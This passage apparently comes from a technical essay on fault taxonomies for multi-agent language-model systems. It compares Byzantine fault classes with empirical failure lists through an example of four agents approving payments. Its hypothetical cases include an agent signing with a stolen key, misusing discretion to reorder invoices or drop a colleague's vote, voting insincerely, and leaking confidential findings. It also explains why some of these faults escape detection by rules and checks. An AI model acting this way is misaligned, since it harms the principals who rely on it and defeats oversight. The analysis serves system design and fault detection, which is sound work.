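Few existing systems fit the contracts. Han matched them to four mechanisms in three independently developed systems but rejected an approval gate, the mechanism most like the payment scheme, because it authorises actions instead of admitting evidence. Han also examined 156 published traces of multi-agent systems, and none contained enough evidence to support a finding that any of the four rules had been violated. For 147, every verdict was "unknown". This result reflects the limits of the traces more than the behaviour of the systems,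 because the people who recorded the traces had not kept the information the contracts require.

### Matching the lists to protocol faults

The next table matches the four schemes to the protocol classes. The matches are approximate because protocol classes describe what happens to an agent's messages and votes, while most of the empirical failure modes describe what led an agent to go wrong.

| Protocol class | MAST | Shah and colleagues | Shekkizhar and colleagues | Han |
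|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | None | Unhandled errors that end a run | None | None |
| Omission | Withheld information; ignored input | Skipped tasks; failed connections; unreadable data | Never contacting another agent; not using its reply | Information that does not reach its recipient |
| Equivocation | None | None | None; the closest is inconsistent records across parties | None |
| Amnesia | None; lost history could cause it | None; errors in stored state could cause it | None; the closest is acting on expired approvals | None; the closest is losing or overwriting shared records |
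| Epistemic fault | Missing, incomplete or incorrect checks | None; survey respondents named it | Unchecked claims; ignored contradictions; undrawn conclusions | Excluded |

Inconsistent records are only a near match for equivocation, because they come from two agents that disagree rather than one that contradicts itself. The near match for amnesia is expired approvals, which are commitments that no longer hold, but an agent with amnesia breaks a commitment that still does. An agent that loses its conversation history might forget a lock and vote for another payment, but it might also vote correctly or not at all.

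These lists omit equivocation and amnesia, but that does not show that the faults are rare. Cemri and colleagues describe most of the systems they studied as assembly lines, hierarchies or stars around a supervisor, and none as a group that collects a quorum of signed votes. An agent cannot break a one-vote rule or a lock if the system has neither. Even where such rules exist, investigators can find a breach only if someone has kept the votes each recipient saw.

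A single protocol class can combine failures that need different remedies. Suppose four agents wrongly approve the forged invoice. A never opens the delivery note, so the company could make A's software require it. B misreads the note, and the company could give B's task to a better model. C notices that the note contradicts the warehouse log but approves anyway, so the company could stop C from approving while a contradiction remains open. D has both documents but does not compare them, which a program could do instead. All four commit the same epistemic fault and their signed votes look alike, so a count of epistemic faults would not show which of these repairs the company needs. Conversely, an agent that approves a genuine invoice without checking it shows a failure mode from MAST but commits no epistemic fault, because its verdict is right.

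Omission is a similarly broad category. A vote may be missing because an agent refused, the connection dropped or the format was unreadable. Shah and colleagues found that mismatched data formats were the most common root cause, at 28 per cent, so a company with missing votes has good reason to check the format before suspecting a refusal.

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, tries to connect the two kinds of list by argument rather than from records. The paper starts with crashes and omissions, then adds refusals, partial results, tasks sent to the wrong agent, and "drift", in which an agent's reliability changes while its public description stays the same. Its central category is "confident-wrong", a fluent but incorrect answer with no sign of doubt. Mittal classes this as a non-hostile Byzantine fault that tends to affect several agents at once. He and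 Yu describe much the same failures as epistemic faults but leave them out of the Byzantine count. Mittal considers an honest refusal useful, since the caller can ask another agent, while He and Yu count an abstention as a fault if the group needed that vote.

Some recorded failures fit no protocol class. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, a vendor and a client filed matching settlements of $24,000, and the result passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential findings about the cause of an outage to justify refusing part of the client's claim. The two parties agreed on a permitted amount and finished the task, so agreement, validity and liveness all held, but the vendor's principal was still worse off.

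## Whether a fixed list of misbehaviour can be complete

A complete list of the ways to break agreement would not include the leak in that negotiation, because the leak did not break agreement. People who call a taxonomy complete may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete by construction | The list pairs a class with its negation, so nothing can fall outside it | The four classes of Haeberlen and Kuznetsov | Only a logical error |
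| Complete for one property of one protocol | A theorem shows that every violation involves a listed fault | Equivocation and amnesia in Tendermint | An error in the proof, or a system that breaks its assumptions |
| Saturated on a sample | Further records of the same kind added no category | MAST | A new kind of failure in other records |
| Probably sufficient | Failures outside the list are rare enough to accept | A design that allows only for crashes | A count of unlisted failures |

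Adding an entry called "other" makes any list complete by construction. Even the two classes "crashed" and "not crashed" cover every agent at every moment. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's classes are also complete by construction, but they are more useful because they show which faults correct agents can detect.

The theorem about Tendermint is more informative because it rules out possibilities, but it applies only to a group with fixed membership. Tendermint's documentation extends the claim to attacks on outsiders, such as the bank, by adding the lunatic class. However, the page with this argument is marked as an unfinished draft, and its procedure for isolating agents with amnesia is still blank.

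Empirical lists are usually not presented as complete. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, describes its taxonomy as a foundation that others should extend and test in deployed systems.

### How often failures stay on the list

How likely a list is to be sufficient depends on how often agents fail in ways it leaves out. In 1992 David Powell, a researcher in fault tolerance, introduced a measure of this called assumption coverage. Freiling and Armknecht's *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage* gives his definition as the probability that a failed component failed in the way the designers assumed. If a failing payment agent falls silent 99 times in 100 and contradicts itself once, the assumption that agents only crash has a coverage of 99 per cent.

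Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, writes the probability that a system works as

P(works) = P(works | X) · P(X) + ε,

where X stands for the assumptions and ε is the probability that the system works although an assumption has failed. A proof can raise P(works | X) to 1, but it has no effect on P(X). Apart from the lucky cases in ε, a proven system is only as dependable as its assumptions.

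An assumption that permits more behaviour has at least as high a coverage, and one that permits any behaviour has a coverage of 1. But tolerating more behaviour takes more components, and more components mean more failures, so the broader assumption isn't necessarily better. In Powell's example, a system has to run for ten hours, and each of its units lasts five years on average. To survive k failures, a design that assumes units only crash needs k + 1 units, and one that allows any behaviour needs 3k + 1.

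Let x be the probability that a given unit fails within the ten hours, which is about 0.00023, and let p be the coverage of the crash assumption. For k = 1, the crash design has two units. It fails if either unit fails in some other way or if both crash, which has a probability of about

2x(1 − p) + x².

The design that allows for any behaviour has four units and fails if any two fail. They form six pairs, so the probability of failure is about 6x². The next table gives the results in failures per million missions.

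| Coverage of the crash assumption | Crash design, two units | Crash design, three units | Any behaviour, four units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 6.8 | 0.31 |
| 99.99% | 0.098 | 0.068 | 0.31 |

At 99 per cent coverage, the stronger assumption requires two fewer units but makes the system about 15 times as likely to fail. A third unit makes the crash design worse, because it is one more unit that can fail in a way the design doesn't allow for. At 99.99 per cent, the crash design is both smaller and more reliable. The two-unit and four-unit designs are equally reliable at about 99.94 per cent, so a designer would have to know the coverage very precisely to choose between them. The calculation also assumes that units fail independently, which is doubtful for agents that share a model or a data source.

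Freiling and Armknecht report from a seminar discussion that engineers can often measure such quantities for accidents, for example by counting how often components fail. But an expert has to judge what attackers might do, and the answer can change suddenly. The defence also influences the attack. A supplier who learns that the payment group tolerates silence but not contradictions will try to cause contradictions, so the 99 per cent figure from past failures no longer applies.

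Estimates of how often failures occur tend to be too optimistic when they aren't based on counts. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a presentation on critical embedded systems, Driscoll warns that designers dismiss failure modes as "not credible" even though these failures can occur far more often than the requirements allow.

### What safety and liveness cover

One argument for completeness needs no estimates. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with a program that stops repeating its last state forever. A property is the set of executions that satisfy it. An execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair the violation. A liveness property is one that every unfinished execution can still satisfy. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the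 intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Suppose the company requires the bank to pay invoice 88 exactly once, after three approvals. Call this requirement P. Its safety part, S, contains every execution in which the bank never pays early or twice, even if it never pays at all. Its liveness part, L, contains every execution except those in S that violate P, which are the ones in which the bank never pays. An execution in both S and L therefore satisfies P.

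L is a liveness property because any unfinished execution can still end up in it. If nothing forbidden has happened yet, the agents can still approve the payment and the bank can make it. If something forbidden has happened, the execution is outside S and therefore already in L.

In the general proof, S is the smallest safety property that contains P, and L is the set of all executions except those in S that violate P. If some unfinished execution had no continuation in L, all its continuations would lie in S but outside P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of S.

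With S and L chosen this way, every execution that violates P is outside exactly one of them. So a list with two entries, "something forbidden happened" and "something required never happened", covers every violation of every requirement on single executions. The Byzantine class covers every agent behaviour that could have caused such a violation.

This coverage is real, but it does little to help the company detect a fault, find its cause or choose a remedy. Suppose the bank pays invoice 88 twice, which violates safety. C and D may have signed for both suppliers on purpose, in which case the company should revoke their keys. Badly configured backup copies of C and D may have voted alongside the originals, in which case the company should fix the configuration. Or the bank's software may have accepted two signatures instead of three, and none of the agents is at fault. The evidence needed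 also differs, since two conflicting signed votes prove equivocation but proving amnesia requires a complete record.

The existence of a decomposition means little by itself. A second theorem by Alpern and Schneider shows that if a system has at least two possible states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. Even a ban on double payments is then equivalent to two requirements, each of which any unfinished execution can still meet, though they would be impractical to work with. The division into safety and liveness is useful because the two kinds of property call for different methods of proof.

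Lists that serve other purposes divide failures differently. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of work on groups of language-model agents, researchers classify failures by system structure, stage of execution or chain of causes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a taxonomy organised by the software layer where an engineer should make the repair. The paper also maps several published lists onto five types of its own. The mapping shows that the five types are broad enough to cover those lists, but the two categories "safety" and "liveness" would cover them too.

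### Harm that breaks no rule

The argument against completeness has two premises and a conclusion.

1. An agent deviates only if it breaks a rule.
2. The rules written for agents leave some harmful conduct open.
3. A list of deviations therefore omits that conduct.

The first premise follows from how the field defines a fault. Gabbay calls a participant faulty if it does not follow the protocol, and Haeberlen and Kuznetsov point out that nobody can define faults other than crashes without reference to an algorithm. Crashes are an exception because an observer can recognise that an agent has stopped without knowing what it should have done next.

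Defining misbehaviour as whatever causes harm would avoid the first premise. But an agent that caused harm by acting on a false record would then be misbehaving, even if it had judged the record as well as anyone could. The protocol proofs would also no longer apply directly to the list, because they assume a limit on how many agents break rules, not on how many do harm.

The second premise is about actual rules, and Tendermint provides examples. A proposer that leaves C's vote out of the participation record breaks no rule. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi also note that in CometBFT, the proposer's application may reorder, remove or add transactions before the proposal goes out. If the company's account covers only one of two invoices, D can put its favourite supplier's invoice first and leave the other supplier unpaid.

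A rule such as "do nothing that harms the company" leaves no gaps, but no program can check it. If the rules specified the right verdict on every invoice, a program could apply them and the company wouldn't need a vote. Agents that vote on matters of judgment therefore need some discretion, and they can misuse it. This is a good reason to expect gaps in any practical set of rules, though it does not prove that every set has them.

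The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies only to lists of deviations. A list of unwanted results can include "a correct agent's vote is missing from the record", whether or not anyone broke a rule.

#### Is the specification to blame?

Defenders of a taxonomy can reply that the gap is in the specification. If the company forbids the conduct, the conduct becomes a deviation and the taxonomy covers it. How much this helps depends on the conduct.

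| Harmful conduct | Rule that would forbid it | Result of adding the rule |
|---|---|---|
| D leaves out C's vote | List every vote that arrived in time | A deviation, but hard to prove without signed receipts |
| D puts its favourite invoice first | Process invoices in order of arrival | A deviation that others can prove if they have a common record of arrivals |
| D votes insincerely | Vote according to your own judgment | A deviation that nobody can observe |
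| The group approves a valid payment that harms the company | Approve only harmless payments | No program can check the rule |

The reply works well for the order of invoices, where the company forgot a rule. It also works for the omitted vote if the company is willing to pay for a receipt system. The taxonomy would list insincere votes without actually covering them.

The last row remains a problem even for a list that includes epistemic faults. He and Yu point out that a decision that meets the stated validity condition is safe to carry out only if the condition covers everything the operator wants to protect. For example, all four agents could approve payment for goods that did arrive and leave the company unable to pay wages, without any agent committing even an epistemic fault.

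The reply is therefore correct that a taxonomy can be complete relative to a specification, and that its author is not responsible for the specification. But the company wants to know what can go wrong with its payments, and a list of the agents' misbehaviour leaves out mistakes by whoever wrote the rules.

### Requirements on many runs at once

Better rules cannot cover every requirement, because some requirements concern the whole set of possible executions rather than any single one. Suppose the company wants B to judge invoices independently of A. In one group, B does so, and the two can both approve, both reject, or disagree in either direction. In another group, B copies A, so their verdicts always match.

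Every run of the copying group is also a possible run of the independent group. A rule applied to one run at a time, such as a list of forbidden runs, therefore cannot reject the copying group without also forbidding something the independent group might do.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) developed a theory of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of permitted executions, and a system satisfies it if all its executions are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, where each system is a set of executions. One of the paper's examples is noninterference, a security policy under which the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Whether one execution is acceptable depends on whether the system could also produce a matching execution without those commands. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms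 for Hyperproperties*, adds that requirements about knowledge and robustness also can't be judged from individual executions.

"The mean response time in each execution is below one second" is an ordinary property, but "the mean over all executions is below one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow execution is acceptable if enough others are fast. The limit e on false approvals is similar to the second, because a company cannot tell from one forged invoice whether more than e agents would approve such invoices 5 per cent or 50 per cent of the time.

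Alpern and Schneider's theorem covers only properties of single executions. Clarkson and Schneider prove the corresponding theorem for hyperproperties, that every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty. If a system is modelled as a set of executions, hyperproperties can also express every requirement on it. Clarkson and Schneider say that this holds by definition, so it is another case of completeness by construction. They had not found complete methods for verifying either safety or liveness hyperproperties.

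A designer can sometimes replace a requirement on many runs taken together with a stricter one on each run. Clarkson and Schneider classify access control as an ordinary property, because an observer can check each operation in a run against the permissions. The company could forbid B to read A's vote before voting, and check every run's log for violations. That prevents B from copying A's vote, but A and B may still depend on the same archive.

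### Five cases that test the lists

The following cases all involve the four payment agents, using Tendermint's voting rules.

- **Borrowed key.** D copies C's key and signs a precommit for supplier Y with it, while C signs one for supplier X in the same round.
- **One text, two readings.** D writes to everyone that the payment is fine once the delivery note is in. A counts this as a yes and B as a no.
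- **Shared false source.** A, B and C rely on the same false archive entry and approve a payment for goods that never arrived.
- **Rule changed mid-vote.** After A and B have approved invoice 88, the company introduces a second delivery check. C then votes under the new rule.
- **Lost record.** C locks on X in round 0, restarts without its records and prevotes for Y in round 1, although nothing has released it from its lock.

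The table shows where each case falls in each list. "None" means that the list has no entry for the case. The entries for the shared false source assume that the rules govern only how agents vote, not whether their verdicts are right.

| Case | Crash to Byzantine | Tendermint | Haeberlen and Kuznetsov | He and Yu | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed key | Byzantine | Equivocation by C | Commission, with C as the suspect | Byzantine | None |
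| One text, two readings | Byzantine if the rules demand a plain yes or no, otherwise none | None | Commission if the rules demand a plain yes or no, otherwise none | Unusable vote | Not asking for clarification |
| Shared false source | None | None | None | Coherent epistemic fault | Missing or incorrect checks |
| Rule changed mid-vote | Depends on which rules apply | None | Depends on which rules apply | Unusable votes | None |
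| Lost record | Byzantine | Amnesia | Commission, if the witnesses have the votes | Byzantine | Losing the conversation history |

In the first case, every list that applies to the double vote attributes it to C. Under Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's assumption about keys, C counts as faulty even if the fault lay with the key store. If the company expels C on this evidence, the thief stays in the group. The theft is harder to notice if C is offline, because then only one vote appears under its name. That vote looks like any other, so Tendermint's list has no entry for it, and in Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's scheme the fault is non-observable.

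Whether an agent has deviated depends on what the specification fixes. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov require each agent to be deterministic but allow different agents to have different algorithms, so A and B can read the same sentence differently and both be correct. If the rules require a plain yes or no, D's sentence is itself the deviation.

Under the broader definition used by Lee and colleagues, relying on the shared false source would count as a Byzantine fault. A, B and C would then all be Byzantine, so the usual theorems would be useless here, even though the three agents followed the voting rules and the group still agreed.

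None of the five lists in the table includes the false archive itself. In their paper on independent quorums, He and Yu put such sources on a separate list of root faults. They require this list to define how each fault takes effect, include any common origin within its scope, give each cause only one entry and state where its scope ends. Completeness is explicitly relative to that stated scope, so a list of faults in individual services and a list of faults in the databases behind them support different claims about the same group.

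No agent misbehaves when the rule changes. In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's definition, a fault instance includes the algorithm the agents should follow, so a vote can be correct under the old rules and faulty under the new ones. To prevent a mixed result, He and Yu make each vote refer to the policy in force as well as the evidence. C's vote then does not match those of A and B, so the three votes cannot form a certificate, and the payment stalls until the agents vote again. Tendermint avoids one version of the problem because the application returns membership changes only after executing a block.

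*FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in software that connects applications to several model providers, criticises the classical lists for ignoring conversation histories, on which language-model systems depend. The criticism is only partly fair in the case of the lost record, because Tendermint's list covers the vote that C casts without its lock, though not the loss itself. *FailureAtlas* also recognises several of its own entries as classical problems in a new form.

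Only He and Yu's scheme has an entry for all five cases. However, it groups the borrowed key and the lost record as Byzantine faults, although the borrowed key calls for safer key storage and the lost record for a lock that survives a restart. It also groups the two readings and the rule change as unusable votes. The company can prevent the two readings with a standard form, and the rule change by settling the rules before a vote begins.

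### Listing what agents may do

Several of these repairs work by restricting the agents' options, without describing any particular misdeed. The company could take this further by specifying every permitted action and rejecting the rest. For example, a small signing program could hold C's key and sign a vote only if all of these conditions hold:

- The vote is on the standard form and names the current version of the rules.
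- The program has not already signed a vote of the same kind in this round.
- The vote respects C's lock, which the program saved to disk before it signed the earlier precommit.

Every action is either permitted or not permitted, so this division is again complete by construction. This time it is also useful, because a program can act on it, and an unforeseen misdeed fails unless it takes the form of a permitted action. The signing program would refuse D's ambiguous sentence if D used the same program, and a restarted C would find its lock. But if D could copy the borrowed key out of the program, D could still sign without the program's approval. The program also wouldn't stop the error caused by the shared false source, because the agents are permitted to approve invoices.

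Strict rules also block legitimate actions that nobody foresaw. If a supplier delivers half the goods and the form has no field for partial payment, careful agents may have to reject the invoice or abstain. If D is Byzantine, one such refusal stalls the payment. The company would need a larger group or a person who can handle exceptions, and that person could make mistakes too.

The rules can specify a vote's form much more easily than its verdict. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that these agents' outputs vary at random and their reasoning is opaque, so a checker can't simply compare C's verdict with the one output a correct agent would have produced.

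Enforcement can also require extra messages. Each recipient can check the form of a vote by itself, but not whether an agent sent different votes to different recipients or withheld one. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov calculated how many extra messages those checks take.

Restricting a system can even break a requirement that it used to meet. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that unpredictably chooses whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a policy that they must not depend on it. If the system is restricted to always output the secret bit, every remaining execution was already permitted, but the output now reveals the secret. Such a restriction can break a hyperproperty, but never a requirement on single executions.

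The payment company could make the same mistake with a list of approved sources. Suppose its agents may look for delivery records anywhere, and in practice they use different services. To protect them from forged web pages, the company then restricts them to its own archive. Each run now meets a stricter standard, but all four agents depend on one source, so a single false entry can mislead them all. Checking each action against the list of permitted actions would not reveal this. The company would have to re-examine the group's sources together after every new restriction.
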